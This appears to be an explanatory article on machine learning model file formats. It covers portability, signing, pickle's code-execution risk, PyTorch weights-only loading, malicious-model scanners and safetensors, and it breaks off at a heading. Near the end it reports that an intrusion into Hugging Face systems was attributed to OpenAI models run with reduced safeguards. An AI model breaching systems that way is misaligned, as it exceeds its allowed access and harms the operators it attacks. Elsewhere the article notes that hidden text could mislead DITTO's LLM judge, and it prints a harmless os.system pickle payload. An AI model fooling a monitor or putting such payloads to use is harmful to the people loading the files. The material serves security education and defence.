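# Shared standards for machine learning model files: portability, signing and encryption

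## What a model file contains and what cryptography can protect

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that a computer adjusted during training. Developers save these numbers in files, along with some of what a user needs to run the model, and other people download the files to run on their own machines. Saving, or serialisation, turns a model in memory into bytes on disk. Loading, or deserialisation, rebuilds the model from those bytes, using software called a loader. Much of this sharing happens on model hubs, which are sites for publishing and downloading models. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) report that Hugging Face, a popular hub, has over 2.1 million models.

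These models come in many file formats, and four are especially common. Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects, and PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and training models, relies on it. Safetensors, from Hugging Face, stores plain arrays of numbers. ONNX, short for Open Neural Network Exchange, is a vendor-neutral format for moving models between frameworks. GGUF comes from llama.cpp, a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. The four differ in how much of a model they hold. This matters when proving that a model is genuine, because a proof about one file covers only what is in that file.

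### The parts of a usable model

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in arrays called tensors. mmapped.blog's *ONNX introduction* works through a small model that takes three numbers as input, returns two, and has 26 weights in four tensors. The software multiplies the input by one tensor and adds another, replaces any negative results with zero, multiplies and adds again with the remaining two tensors, and squeezes each result into the range between 0 and 1. These operations and the links between them form the computation graph. The weights are useless without this graph. If the software skipped the step that replaces negative results with zero, the same weights would give different outputs for some inputs.

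Many models come without a graph and depend instead on model code, usually a Python class that carries out the same operations. The code needs a configuration, the settings that fix the model's size and shape. Hugging Face's *Models*, a lesson in an online course, gives the example of BERT, an early 12-layer language model from Google. Saving it with Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, produces two files: model.safetensors, which holds the weights, and config.json, which holds the settings needed to build the architecture. The code that turns those settings into operations is in the library, not in either file, so the recipient must also have the library.

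A language model also needs a tokenizer, because it computes with numbers and people give it text. The tokenizer splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In the BERT lesson, the sentence "Hello, I'm a single sentence!" becomes twelve numbers. The first, 101, and the last, 102, are special markers used in training. The same numbers would stand for different tokens in another model's vocabulary, so the wrong tokenizer can ruin the output of a model whose weights are intact.

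Chat models also have a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the single run of text that the model continues. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two models trained further from Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct needs a marker at the start and end of each user message, while Zephyr-7B needs markers that give each speaker's role. With the wrong markers, both would perform drastically worse. The template for Google's Gemma 4 runs to about 250 lines, with loops and conditions, according to *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* by NobodyWho, which makes software for running language models locally. NobodyWho adds that the software must recognize the token that marks the end of an answer, or it will generate text forever, and that developers often recommend settings for choosing each next token from the probabilities that the model computes.

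### What each format carries

The table shows which of these parts each format has a place for. "Separate" means that the part normally travels in another file.

| Part | Pickle (PyTorch) | Safetensors | ONNX | GGUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, but large ones in separate files | Yes, often at reduced precision |
| Computation graph or model code | Names of classes, not their code | No | Yes, a graph | No, only the architecture's name |
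| Configuration | Partly, if the whole model was saved | Separate | In the graph; text-generation settings separate | Yes |
| Tokenizer | Separate | Separate | Separate | Yes |
| Chat template | Separate | Separate | Separate | Yes |

A pickled model depends on code outside the file, although people often describe it as complete. *Saving and Loading Models* (Inkawhich, 2018), the official PyTorch tutorial, explains that a developer can save either the weights alone or the entire model object. Even when the entire object is saved, pickle stores a path to the file that defines the model's class, not the class itself, so the recipient also needs that file. The file extension does not reliably show which kind of save was used. *Common AI Model Formats* (ngxson, 2025) describes .pt files as whole models and .pth files as weights with some metadata, whereas Inkawhich treats the two extensions as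 interchangeable.

Of the four formats, only ONNX carries the computation graph. The GGUF specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, lists a graph as a possible future extension that still needs discussion. GGUF is otherwise the most complete, with fields for the configuration, tokenizer and chat template, but many of these fields are optional, so a given file may lack them.

Digregorio and colleagues call a format self-contained if a single loading command can restore the whole model from it. ONNX meets this definition, but the definition is too broad for language models. Volt Active Data, a data-processing company, requires five files for an ONNX language model: the graph, the weights, the text-generation settings and two tokenizer files. A signature on the graph file alone would not cover the contents of the other four. Safetensors models have the same weakness. As ngxson points out, their chat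 template is in a small text file that anyone can edit without touching the weights.

### Three meanings of portability

People call a model portable when its file opens on another system, when the model runs there, or when it gives the same outputs there. These are separate properties, and the formats differ in how well they support each one.

Opening the file is the easiest step. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header follows in JSON, a text format that most programming languages can read, and the rest of the file is numbers. The library that reads the format is about 400 lines of code, according to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*. Pickle files are less portable because their data format is specific to Python. The official documentation, Python's *pickle*, warns that programs in other languages may be unable to reconstruct the objects.

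To run the model, the recipient's software must also be able to carry out its operations. Software can load a safetensors file of an unfamiliar architecture, but only as a set of labelled arrays. Some models cannot be converted to GGUF at all, ngxson notes, because llama.cpp does not support them. ONNX was designed for this problem, and its graph lets the recipient run a model without the original model code. The recipient's software still has to implement every operation in the graph, and for complex architectures developers may have to write some of them by hand, which may make the model slower.

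Getting the same outputs is harder still, because the file can open and the model can run even when the outputs differ, so only comparing the outputs would reveal the difference. This can happen even when the file and the code are identical. Some layers behave differently in training and in use, and a developer who forgets the command that switches them over gets inconsistent results, according to Inkawhich. Converting between formats can also change the outputs. Weights in a GGUF file may differ from the originals through quantisation, which stores them at lower numerical precision to make the model smaller and faster. ggml also cautions that tokenization from the vocabulary inside the file may be less accurate than the original tokenizer. Two GGUF files with similar names can come from different converters and respond differently to the same prompt, according to *Choose a model that fits*,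 a page of an online course.

### Hashes, signatures, certificates and encryption

Cryptography can show whether a model file is the one its maker released, though it doesn't help with portability. The basic tool is the hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns a file containing only the word "hello" into a string of 64 digits and letters that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter changes only one byte of the file, but the new hash begins 185f8db3 and bears no resemblance to the old one. The hash is the same length however large the file is, so a user can check a model of many gigabytes by comparing two short strings.

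A hash alone does not stop a deliberate attacker, who can replace both the file and the published hash. A digital signature addresses this with two linked keys. The maker keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone can check the signature with the public key.

RSA, one of the older signature methods, is simple enough to do by hand with very small numbers. In this example, the private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 33. The file contains the word "hello", and the maker signs only the first digit of its hash, which is 2. The maker raises 2 to the power 7, which gives 128, and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. A user who receives the file raises 29 to the power 3, which gives 24,389, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2. The user also hashes the file, finds that the first digit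 is 2, and accepts it. If an attacker has changed the file to "Hello", its hash begins with 1, which doesn't match the 2 from the signature, so the check fails. To forge a signature for the altered file, the attacker would need the private key. Anyone could work out the private key with numbers this small, so real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, and real signatures cover the entire hash.

The user in this example knows that the holder of a certain private key signed the file, but not who that person is. An attacker could sign a false model with a new key and publish the matching public key under the real developer's name. To guard against this, an organisation that the user already trusts can sign a certificate stating that a public key belongs to a particular person or company. This protection depends on how well the organisation checks that claim.

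Python's documentation suggests a related technique, HMAC, for detecting changes to pickled data. In HMAC, the maker and the user share one secret key. This works if they trust each other, but not on a public hub, where anyone who could check a file could also forge one.

Encryption scrambles a model file so that only someone with the right key can read it. A company might use it to deliver a model without revealing the weights to outsiders. Encryption alone does not show the recipient who created the file.

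Four properties of a model file are easy to confuse. Integrity means the file has not changed since its maker signed it, and authenticity means it comes from the person or company it appears to come from. Confidentiality concerns who can read the file. Safety concerns whether the model behaves well and whether loading it does any harm. A signature addresses only integrity and authenticity.

A harmful model can carry a valid signature. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites reports of pickle models on Hugging Face that, when loaded, stole passwords or opened a remote connection to the victim's computer. If the uploaders had signed those files, every signature would have been valid. A signature would also be valid on a model that its own developer trained badly or trained to misbehave. The signature does reliably identify who released the file, so a company can, for instance,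 refuse to load anything from publishers it does not know.

### The cost of many formats

Having many formats makes more work for everyone who handles models. mmapped.blog calls the field "a zoo of competing frameworks". Digregorio and colleagues listed thirteen combinations of format and setting for saving or loading a model, counting only the methods that five popular frameworks document. Each format needs its own loader and its own scanner, because a program that looks for malicious code has to understand the file's structure. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, lists all the obvious formats for its commercial scanner, as well as formats specific to Huawei and Rockchip processors. Hardware makers once had to support every framework separately, and improvements for one did nothing for users of another, according to Vulkan's *Model Formats*, part of the documentation for a graphics and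 computing interface.

Tools can convert a model from one format to another, but conversion breaks the signature because a signature covers the file's exact bytes. This happens even when the converter does not quantise the weights and every value stays the same, because the new format arranges the data differently and adds its own header. Converting back may not restore the original file either. When the Transformers library loads a GGUF file, it expands the weights to 32-bit numbers, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. This cannot recover precision that quantisation has already discarded. Correcting the chat template of a GGUF model also means writing a new file.

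The user's software cannot distinguish these legitimate changes from tampering, because the original signature fails in both cases. The person who converts the file, often not the original developer, can sign the result, but the new signature shows only that the converter released the file, not that it derives from the model named on its label. GGUF has fields for the source model and its author, which help with tracing a file's history, but anyone who writes a GGUF file can put anything in them. To provide evidence of origin, the converter would have to sign an attestation, a claim that ties the hash of the new file to the hash of the old one. The user would still have to trust the converter or repeat the conversion.

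## Pickle: a format that can run code when a model is loaded

A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loader carries out to rebuild a model. Some instructions import and call Python functions. Developers need them to restore complicated objects, but an attacker can use them to run a program on the computer of anyone who loads the file. Python's documentation therefore warns users never to unpickle data from an untrusted source. Many popular models still come as pickle files, so framework developers and researchers have built several defences, none of which gives full protection.

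### How opening a file runs code

Python reads a pickle file with a small virtual machine, a program that carries out simple instructions one at a time. The machine keeps its values on a stack, a pile in which each instruction adds items to the top or takes them off. Most instructions only build ordinary data, such as numbers, text and lists. Python's documentation also gives a harmless example of a file that does more:

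`cos\nsystem\n(S'echo hello world'\ntR.`

Each `\n` is a line break. The machine reads the file from left to right:

| Part of the file | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| `c`, `os`, `system` | Imports `os.system`, a function that runs operating system commands, and puts it on the stack |
| `(` | Puts a marker on the stack |
| `S'echo hello world'` | Puts the text "echo hello world" on the stack |
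| `t` | Bundles everything above the marker into a set of arguments |
| `R` | Calls the function with those arguments |
| `.` | Stops and returns whatever is on top of the stack |

Loading this file is enough to print "hello world" on the screen. It returns the number 0 rather than a model, because 0 is the operating system's code for a successful command. With another command in place of `echo`, the same instructions could delete files or send passwords to a stranger.

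The format includes function calls because some objects cannot be rebuilt from stored values alone. A Python class can therefore name a function, and its arguments, for pickle to call at loading time. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a tensor class that names a function for reading weights from a file. As with classes, pickle stores only the function's name and looks it up among the software on the user's computer. An attacker can name any function there, including the ones that run commands.

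A harmful file can hide its use of a dangerous function. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the risky instructions into those that import something, those that call it and those that alter an existing object. A file can use the last kind to change a lookup table in the running Python program, so that a later instruction imports a dangerous function without naming it. To catch this, a security tool has to follow the effects of earlier instructions as well as check names.

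### Why developers adopted pickle and still use it

Pickle comes with Python, the main language of machine learning, and can save almost any Python object with one command. PyTorch's save function uses it by default. According to *Serialization semantics*, in PyTorch's current documentation, the function normally produces a ZIP archive that holds the tensors' numbers in separate files, plus a pickle file with instructions for assembling them. Most of a large model file is therefore plain numbers, and the danger is in the small set of instructions. Safetensors, the main replacement for pickle, has no such instructions.

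A model in scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning methods, is a Python object with its own class and settings, and pickle can save the whole object. The library's documentation also suggests joblib and cloudpickle, related tools that can also run code when a model is loaded. Developers can convert a model to ONNX instead, but Digregorio and colleagues point out that they lose the original object and that the converter does not support many of the library's model types.

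Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025. A repository is a page that holds a model's files, and the study counted those with at least 1,000 downloads a month as popular. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickle. Qin and colleagues found a much lower share, 9.3%, among 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two figures do not measure a decline, because only the earlier study included old models that people still download. Kellas and colleagues also relied on file extensions, whereas Qin and colleagues checked doubtful files and ruled out 580 that did not need pickle. Developers still use pickle for new models. The recent ones include files from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and users download the most popular one 7.2 million times a month.

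People still use pickle partly out of habit, since PyTorch users know it and get it by default. Kellas and colleagues add that converting models to other formats can be difficult, and that developers who do convert a model often keep the pickle copy for older software. People can also reintroduce pickle when they adapt a model. The developers of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released their models as safetensors, but some people who trained them further added a pickle file containing the training settings.

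### PyTorch's weights-only loading

PyTorch's main defence is a setting called `weights_only`. When it is on, PyTorch replaces Python's pickle machine with a restricted version that cannot import anything new and calls only functions on an approved list. The list covers the functions needed to rebuild plain tensors and a few simple types. The "hello world" file would fail to load because `os.system` is not on the list.

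PyTorch introduced the setting in 2022 but left it off by default. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced that the setting would be turned on by default, and cited an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, who had attacked the training of large models partly by putting malicious code into saved copies. PyTorch made the change in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, according to Weekly Project News. The setting is still on by default in version 2.13, unless a developer chooses a different pickle module.

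The restricted machine has had serious flaws of its own. On 18 April 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, reported that a malicious file could run code even with the setting on. The flaw is rated critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and affected PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. OSV lists version 2.6.0 as the fix, the same release that made the setting the default. Users of older versions who had turned the setting on for protection were still exposed. The original report, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, notes that PyTorch's documentation had treated this way of loading as safe.

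Another flaw became public in January 2026. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a malicious file that could corrupt memory and possibly run code. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, the restricted machine did not properly check some instructions, or check that a tensor's declared size matched its data. PyTorch 2.10 fixed this. PyTorch now warns that memory corruption may still be possible, and that weights-only loading does not stop files designed to crash or hang the program. Weights-only loading removes the easiest attacks, but users still have to keep PyTorch up to date.

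The setting also rejects many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model that the setting blocked. Users had downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. When a model fails to load, PyTorch shows an error message that suggests either approving the missing functions or turning the restriction off, but only if the user trusts the source.

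Some libraries turn the restriction off for the user. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this in its loading code because it needs functions that are not on PyTorch's list. Someone who loads a Flair model may not realise that PyTorch's default no longer protects them. An administrator can use a system setting to force the restriction on for every program, but models that need functions outside the list will then fail to load.

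### PickleBall: a separate policy for each library

Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to load more of these models without allowing every function. A flair model needs functions that PyTorch's list doesn't permit, but flair's source code shows roughly which ones. PickleBall starts from the definition of the model's class and records what pickle would have to import and call to rebuild the model. It then does the same for every type of object the class contains, and for the types those contain, until it finds no new types.

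The result is a policy with two lists, one of what a file may import and a much shorter one of functions it may call. For flair, the lists have 1,186 and 62 entries. If a file imports something not on the import list, PickleBall replaces it with an empty stand-in and stops with an error only if the model tries to use it. This helps with harmless models that carry leftovers from training, such as a record of where the developer saved the results.

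In a test on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries, PickleBall blocked every malicious model and loaded 201 of the harmless ones (79.8%). PyTorch's weights-only setting also blocked every malicious model but loaded only 157 harmless ones (62.3%). Creating a PickleBall policy took a median of 14 seconds per library, and enforcing it added less than 2% to the typical loading time.

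Of the 51 harmless models that failed, 44 were YOLO models, which detect objects in images. Many of these referred to the same code by different names, which PickleBall failed to match. The results also relied on the researchers editing the source code of five libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse it, so the tool is not yet fully automatic.

PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models is encouraging, but no one had designed those models to defeat it. An attacker who knew the policy could look for a harmful way to combine the functions it permits. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but say the question needs more research.

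### Is scanning enough?

A scanner examines a file before anyone loads it and reports suspicious contents. Scanning does not change how models load, so harmless models still work, and a hub can scan each file once for all its users. Hugging Face scans files with PickleScan and other tools. If scanners were reliable, developers could keep using pickle and leave security to the hub.

Most scanners rely on lists of function names. ModelScan has a list of forbidden functions, Fickling has a list of permitted ones, and PickleScan uses both. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan missed nine of the 84 malicious models (10.7%). Five used harmful functions that were not on its list, and three used functions that fetched more code during loading. ModelTracer, which loads the model and monitors its behavior, missed 40 (47.6%). It flagged actions such as opening a network connection, but not reading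 or writing files.

Qin and colleagues compared three scanners with their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files:

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

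The error rates leave out files that a scanner could not read, which makes some tools look better than they are. ModelScan missed seven malicious files, and its 8.4% rate implies that it scanned only about 83 of the 92. About 16 malicious files (17%) therefore passed or produced no result. PickleScan's 0% rate leaves out seven unusually packaged files in which the machine learning framework could find the pickle instructions but the scanner could not.

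Scanners also raise false alarms. Many YOLO models use a Python function called `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name. Attackers can use it too, so a scanner that checks only function names must either flag harmless models or risk missing harmful ones. Among recent popular pickle files with a Hugging Face scan result, Qin and colleagues found 5,840 labelled safe, 2,998 labelled with a caution and 21 labelled unsafe. They inspected the 21 by hand and found them all harmless. With a caution on about a third of the files, users have to judge the risk themselves and may learn to ignore the warnings.

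DITTO tries to solve this by looking at how a file uses each function. It has the framework unpack the file as usual, then intercepts the pickle instructions just before they run. It works through them without carrying out the risky ones, and records what each would have imported, called or changed. It then discards the routine steps and gives the rest to a large language model, which judges whether they look like ordinary model loading. For one malicious file from Hugging Face, the filtering cut 258 recorded steps to two, leaving only the import of a function that runs text as Python code and its use on the attacker's text.

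In the main test, DITTO caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged about seven harmless ones per run. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, PickleScan would flag about 287 harmless files for every malicious one, while DITTO would flag about seven. But the rates may differ on typical files, because most of the test files came from a group for which Hugging Face's scanner had no valid result.

DITTO's accuracy also depends heavily on the language model. The main test used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no mistakes, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Those 24 were demonstrations that ran a command without doing real damage, so these misses are partly a disagreement about what counts as malicious, but a user who wants no unexpected commands to run would still want a warning. An attacker could also hide text in the file to mislead the language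 model. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but the researchers acknowledge that more sophisticated attempts might succeed.

Scanning is therefore useful but not enough, because attackers can run a public scanner on their own files and keep changing them until they pass. A restricted loader is a stronger defence against code execution because it refuses anything not on its list, so it does not have to recognise an attack. The two work well together because the scanner can help users decide what to do with models that the loader rejects.

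### Keras and the promise of safe loading

Replacing pickle with a text format does not necessarily prevent a model from running code when it is loaded. Keras, a framework for building neural networks, describes a model's structure in JSON inside a ZIP archive, but the model can include a Lambda layer, a step that holds the developer's own Python code. A setting called `safe_mode`, on by default, is supposed to stop that code from running when a user opens someone else's model.

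Digregorio and colleagues found ways around Keras's safe mode. The JSON could name almost any Python function as a layer, including one that runs operating system commands, and Keras would call it during loading. In response, the developers limited imports in Keras 3.9 to a list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. The researchers then found functions inside Keras that an attacker could misuse, including one that turns safe mode off, and the developers added further restrictions. Keras also ignored the safe mode setting without warning for models in its older HDF5 format.

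Google's security team declined to fix the HDF5 problem, telling the researchers that safe mode was not reliable enough to count as a security boundary and that "models are code". The Keras developers disagreed and extended safe mode to the older format in version 3.11.3. The researchers found three more flaws in Skops, a library that offers a more secure way to save scikit-learn models. All six flaws allowed a file to run code during loading. Although JSON is only text, a loader that uses it to choose which functions to call has much the same weakness as pickle.

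Hugging Face's scanners did not reliably catch these attacks. With the company's permission, the researchers uploaded their test files several weeks after the flaws became public. Two malicious Skops files were labeled "Safe" because none of the scanners supported the format. PickleScan flagged a malicious pickle file when its name ended in .pkl, but reported "not a pickle" when the same file's name ended in .skops. Harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer were also labeled "Unsafe".

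The researchers also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average comfort with loading a shared Keras model was 4.5 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on. The number worried about code execution fell from 44 to 8. Comfort rose less with PyTorch's weights-only setting, from 5.9 to 7.0. Thirty-nine of the 53 said they would feel more comfortable with a model from a hub that scans files.

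The survey was small, and the researchers recruited people through social media and direct contact. Safe mode does block simple attacks, so some increase in comfort is reasonable. The researchers did not test the same setting under a neutral name, so the results cannot show how much of the effect came from the word "safe". Still, they suggest that many users trust the setting more than Google's security team does.

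### What a signature adds

PyTorch advises users to turn off its restriction only for files from trusted sources, so users need to know where a file came from. A digital signature can confirm the source even of a pickle file, since tools such as OpenSSF Model Signing work with any format. Someone who needs a flair model could check that a developer they trust signed it. They have to check before loading the model, because malicious code in the file may run during loading.

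A harmful file can carry a valid signature, so this check's value depends on who signs the model and when. In a case like the one at ByteDance, it would reveal a change made to a saved model after signing. It would not help if the intern had made the change before signing or had access to the signing key. Weights-only loading could still block the code in both cases, so it is worth leaving on even for a signed model.

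## Safetensors: weights stored as plain data

A safetensors file contains numbers and a description of them, with no instructions for the loader to carry out. Hugging Face released the format in September 2022 to replace pickle, whose files can run code when someone loads them. Safetensors solves that problem for the weights, but a model usually comes with more files, and several incidents in 2026 involved code in those other files.

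### The layout of a file

The first eight bytes of the file store the length of the JSON header as an integer. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The tensors' raw bytes follow the header, one tensor after another.

Take a 2×2 tensor named "test", with 1 and 2 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second. It uses 32-bit floats, a common number type that takes four bytes per number. Its header is:

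`{"test":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

The two offsets mark where the tensor starts and ends, counting from the first byte after the header. They are 16 bytes apart, the size of four numbers of four bytes each.

This header is 60 bytes long. Hugging Face's library adds spaces to the end of a header until its length is a multiple of 8, so here it adds four and N becomes 64. The padding makes the numbers start at a position divisible by 8, which suits the way processors read memory. The whole file is 8 + 64 + 16 = 88 bytes:

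| Position | Contents | Bytes in hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Header length, 64 | 40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00 |
| 8–67 | The JSON text above | 7B 22 74 65 … |
| 68–71 | Four spaces | 20 20 20 20 |
| 72–75 | 1.0 | 00 00 80 3F |
| 76–79 | 2.0 | 00 00 00 40 |
| 80–83 | 3.0 | 00 00 40 40 |
| 84–87 | 4.0 | 00 00 80 40 |

Padding the header is optional. The library's source code (*tensor.rs* on docs.rs) includes an 84-byte sample file with a 2×2 tensor and an unpadded 60-byte header, and the loader accepts it. The same tensor can therefore be stored in two valid files with different hashes, and a signature made for one would fail on the other.

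### What the loader checks

Before it returns any tensors, the loader checks that the header is well formed and matches the data. Each check blocks a particular kind of harmful or broken file:

| Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The header is at most 100 million bytes (100 MB) | A huge header that uses up the computer's memory |
| Each tensor starts exactly where the previous one ends | Hidden data in a gap, or a small file that fills memory by presenting the same bytes as many tensors |
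| Each tensor's size matches its shape and number type | Software reading beyond the end of a tensor |
| The size calculation does not overflow | An enormous shape that passes as a small one |
| The last tensor ends at the last byte of the file | A second file attached to the end, or a crash because data is missing |

The overflow check is needed because a 64-bit counter wraps around to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1. A tensor with 2³² rows and 2³² columns has 2⁶⁴ elements, so a program without this check would calculate its size as zero and accept it as an empty tensor. The safetensors loader stops with an error when a multiplication exceeds the limit.

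The written rules and the code differ in one small way. The rules require the header to begin with an opening brace, but the developers have disabled the check for this, with a note to add it in version 0.4.0. The library had reached version 0.8.0 by May 2026, according to a package list from CERN, the physics laboratory. A header that starts with a space would therefore load in Hugging Face's library but fail in a program that follows the written rules.

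### Reading one tensor at a time

The offsets let a program read one tensor without reading the others. It reads the first eight bytes to find N, then looks up the tensor's name in the header. The tensor's data begins at position 8 + N + its start offset.

An article on Zenn, a site for programmers, describes SmolLM-135M, a small language model whose file has a 30,368-byte header. The first tensor, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, has 49,152 rows and 576 columns of 32-bit floats. Its offsets are 0 and 113,246,208, so a program that needs only this tensor can skip to position 30,376 in the file and read about 113 MB.

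This is most useful when developers split a model across several processors because it is too large for one, since each processor can load just its own share. Hugging Face's documentation for the library, *safetensors*, reports that loading BLOOM, a large language model, onto eight graphics processors took 45 seconds with safetensors and ten minutes with ordinary PyTorch weights. These figures date from 2023 or earlier, so they may not reflect how fast PyTorch is now.

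Signatures can undo some of this benefit, because a program has to read every byte to check a hash of the whole file, even if it needs only one tensor. A separate hash for each tensor would avoid this.

### The 2023 audit

Some of the loader's checks came out of a security audit. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the library in March 2023, and two consultants spent a week on it. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) described ten findings, none of high severity. Three were medium, three were low, three were informational, and the auditors could not rate the last one. None of the findings showed a safetensors file running code when loaded.

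The most notable finding was that the loader did not properly check the header against the data. It confirmed that the tensors followed one another, but not that they filled the file. An attacker could attach a Keras model to the end of a safetensors file, and some programs would load one model while others loaded the other. To demonstrate this, the auditors made their PDF report also work as a ZIP archive containing four example files. The data could also be too short, which would crash a program when it tried to read the missing numbers. The other two medium findings were the overflow problem and a shortage of tests with deliberately harmful files.

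A low-severity finding concerned duplicate names in the JSON header, for which JSON has no fixed rule. Hugging Face's library rejects such a header, but Python's standard JSON reader keeps the second entry and a popular reader for Go keeps the first. The same file could therefore load as different models in different programs. Hugging Face's documentation now bans duplicate names but warns that some software may not enforce the ban.

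The auditors reviewed Hugging Face's fixes in April 2023 and counted nine of the ten findings as resolved. The loader now rejects files with leftover bytes or sizes that overflow. The remaining finding was that the library allowed tensors with no elements. Hugging Face banned them at first, but PyTorch and other libraries produce them, so it allowed them again.

Some of the nine fixes were only warnings. The auditors found that Hugging Face's script for converting PyTorch files to safetensors loaded pickle files without restrictions, so a malicious model could run code during the conversion. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message. In February 2024, researchers at HiddenLayer, another security company, described how an attacker could hijack Hugging Face's online conversion service, which also loaded PyTorch files unsafely. Converting a model to safetensors protects the people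 who download it later, but whoever does the conversion still has to open the pickle file.

Hugging Face did not adopt the auditors' suggested changes to the format itself. The auditors wanted every file to begin with fixed bytes that identify it as safetensors, followed by a version number, and wanted to replace JSON in the long term. Without fixed opening bytes, an attacker may be able to choose a header length that looks like the start of another format. The header limit rules out some of these choices but not all. A version number would make it easier to add signatures, because old software could recognise a newer file and refuse it rather than ignore the signature.

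### The move to the PyTorch Foundation

Hugging Face no longer owns the format. The company announced on 8 April 2026, in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation*, that the project had joined the PyTorch Foundation, a group of open-source AI projects under the non-profit Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and code repository and governs the project. The project's page on the PyTorch site, *Safetensors*, dates the transfer to March.

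Hugging Face's two core maintainers still lead the daily work and have seats on the Technical Steering Committee. Developers from other companies can now become maintainers through a documented process, so control may spread over time. Existing files and software continue to work.

The maintainers are also working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch can save models as safetensors. This could have a larger effect than the change of ownership, because pickle is still PyTorch's default. The announcement also lists plans to load tensors directly onto graphics processors and support more low-precision number types. It lists no plans for signing or encryption.

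### How widely developers use it

In the same announcement, Hugging Face calls safetensors the default format on its hub and says that "tens of thousands of models" use it. That figure is probably loose, because even 100,000 models would be less than 5% of the hub's 2.1 million, a surprisingly small share for a default format.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of adoption, examined 1,032 Hugging Face repositories that predated safetensors and were updated in 2024. Of 4,889 changes to their model files, 418 (9%) added a safetensors file. Use of the format grew from 2023, but PyTorch's pickle-based format remained the most common in every year of the study. Because the sample excludes models first published after September 2022, it almost certainly understates how common safetensors is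 among new models.

Most of the 418 changes (95.7%) came from Hugging Face's conversion tool, which converts a PyTorch file and sends the repository's owner a pull request, a proposal to add the new file. Across 35,094 repositories, owners accepted 13.9% of these proposals and left 83.5% open. Casey and colleagues see this as a possible sign that developers distrust the tool or the format, but anyone can use the tool on any public repository, so many owners may not have asked for the file or noticed the proposal. The acceptance rate also rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024.

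About 98.7% of the repositories that switched to safetensors still had their old PyTorch pickle files. Anyone who loads one of those files doesn't get the protection of safetensors. The two copies can also diverge if the developer updates only one.

Casey and colleagues also read 418 discussions on Stack Overflow, GitHub and Hugging Face to learn what developers thought of the format. Many were about practical problems, such as loading or converting a file. Some developers worried about the dangers of pickle, but one wrote that the point was faster loading more than precaution.

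Developers also worried that conversion might break their models. In 27 pull requests with at least two human comments, a key concern was checking that the new file worked. Some developers reported files that would not load or that performed worse than the originals. One converted file gave the output of the ordinary model rather than the version the developer had refined.

The researchers suggest that safetensors may be damaging some models, but they did not test the files. Saving numbers as raw bytes should not change them, so the conversion or loading software is a more likely cause. Many language models, for instance, use the same tensor at the input and the output. Safetensors does not let two names share the same bytes, so the software has to store the tensor once and reconnect it when the model loads. If the software doesn't reconnect it, the model may give the wrong output even though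 every stored number is correct. Developers can check for this by running the old and new files on the same inputs and comparing the outputs.

### What the format leaves out

A safetensors file contains no computation graph, so the code that runs the model must come from elsewhere. It also has no signature or encryption. The loader checks only the file's structure, so it would accept altered weights. In the 2×2 example, changing the byte 3F to BF turns the first number from 1 into −1, and the file still passes every check.

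Developers can add text notes to the header, such as the name of the model's maker, but so can anyone else who edits the file. Developers could also put a signature there, but the format does not define one, so other software would have no standard way to check it. CryptoTensors, an extension of safetensors, adds both signing and encryption.

Without signatures, users depend on the hub to send them the right file. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to get into several of Hugging Face's internal systems. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reports that OpenAI later attributed the attack to its own models, which it was evaluating with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had changed any public models. If developers had signed those models with keys kept outside the hub, users could have checked for themselves that the files were unchanged.

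### Code that comes with the weights

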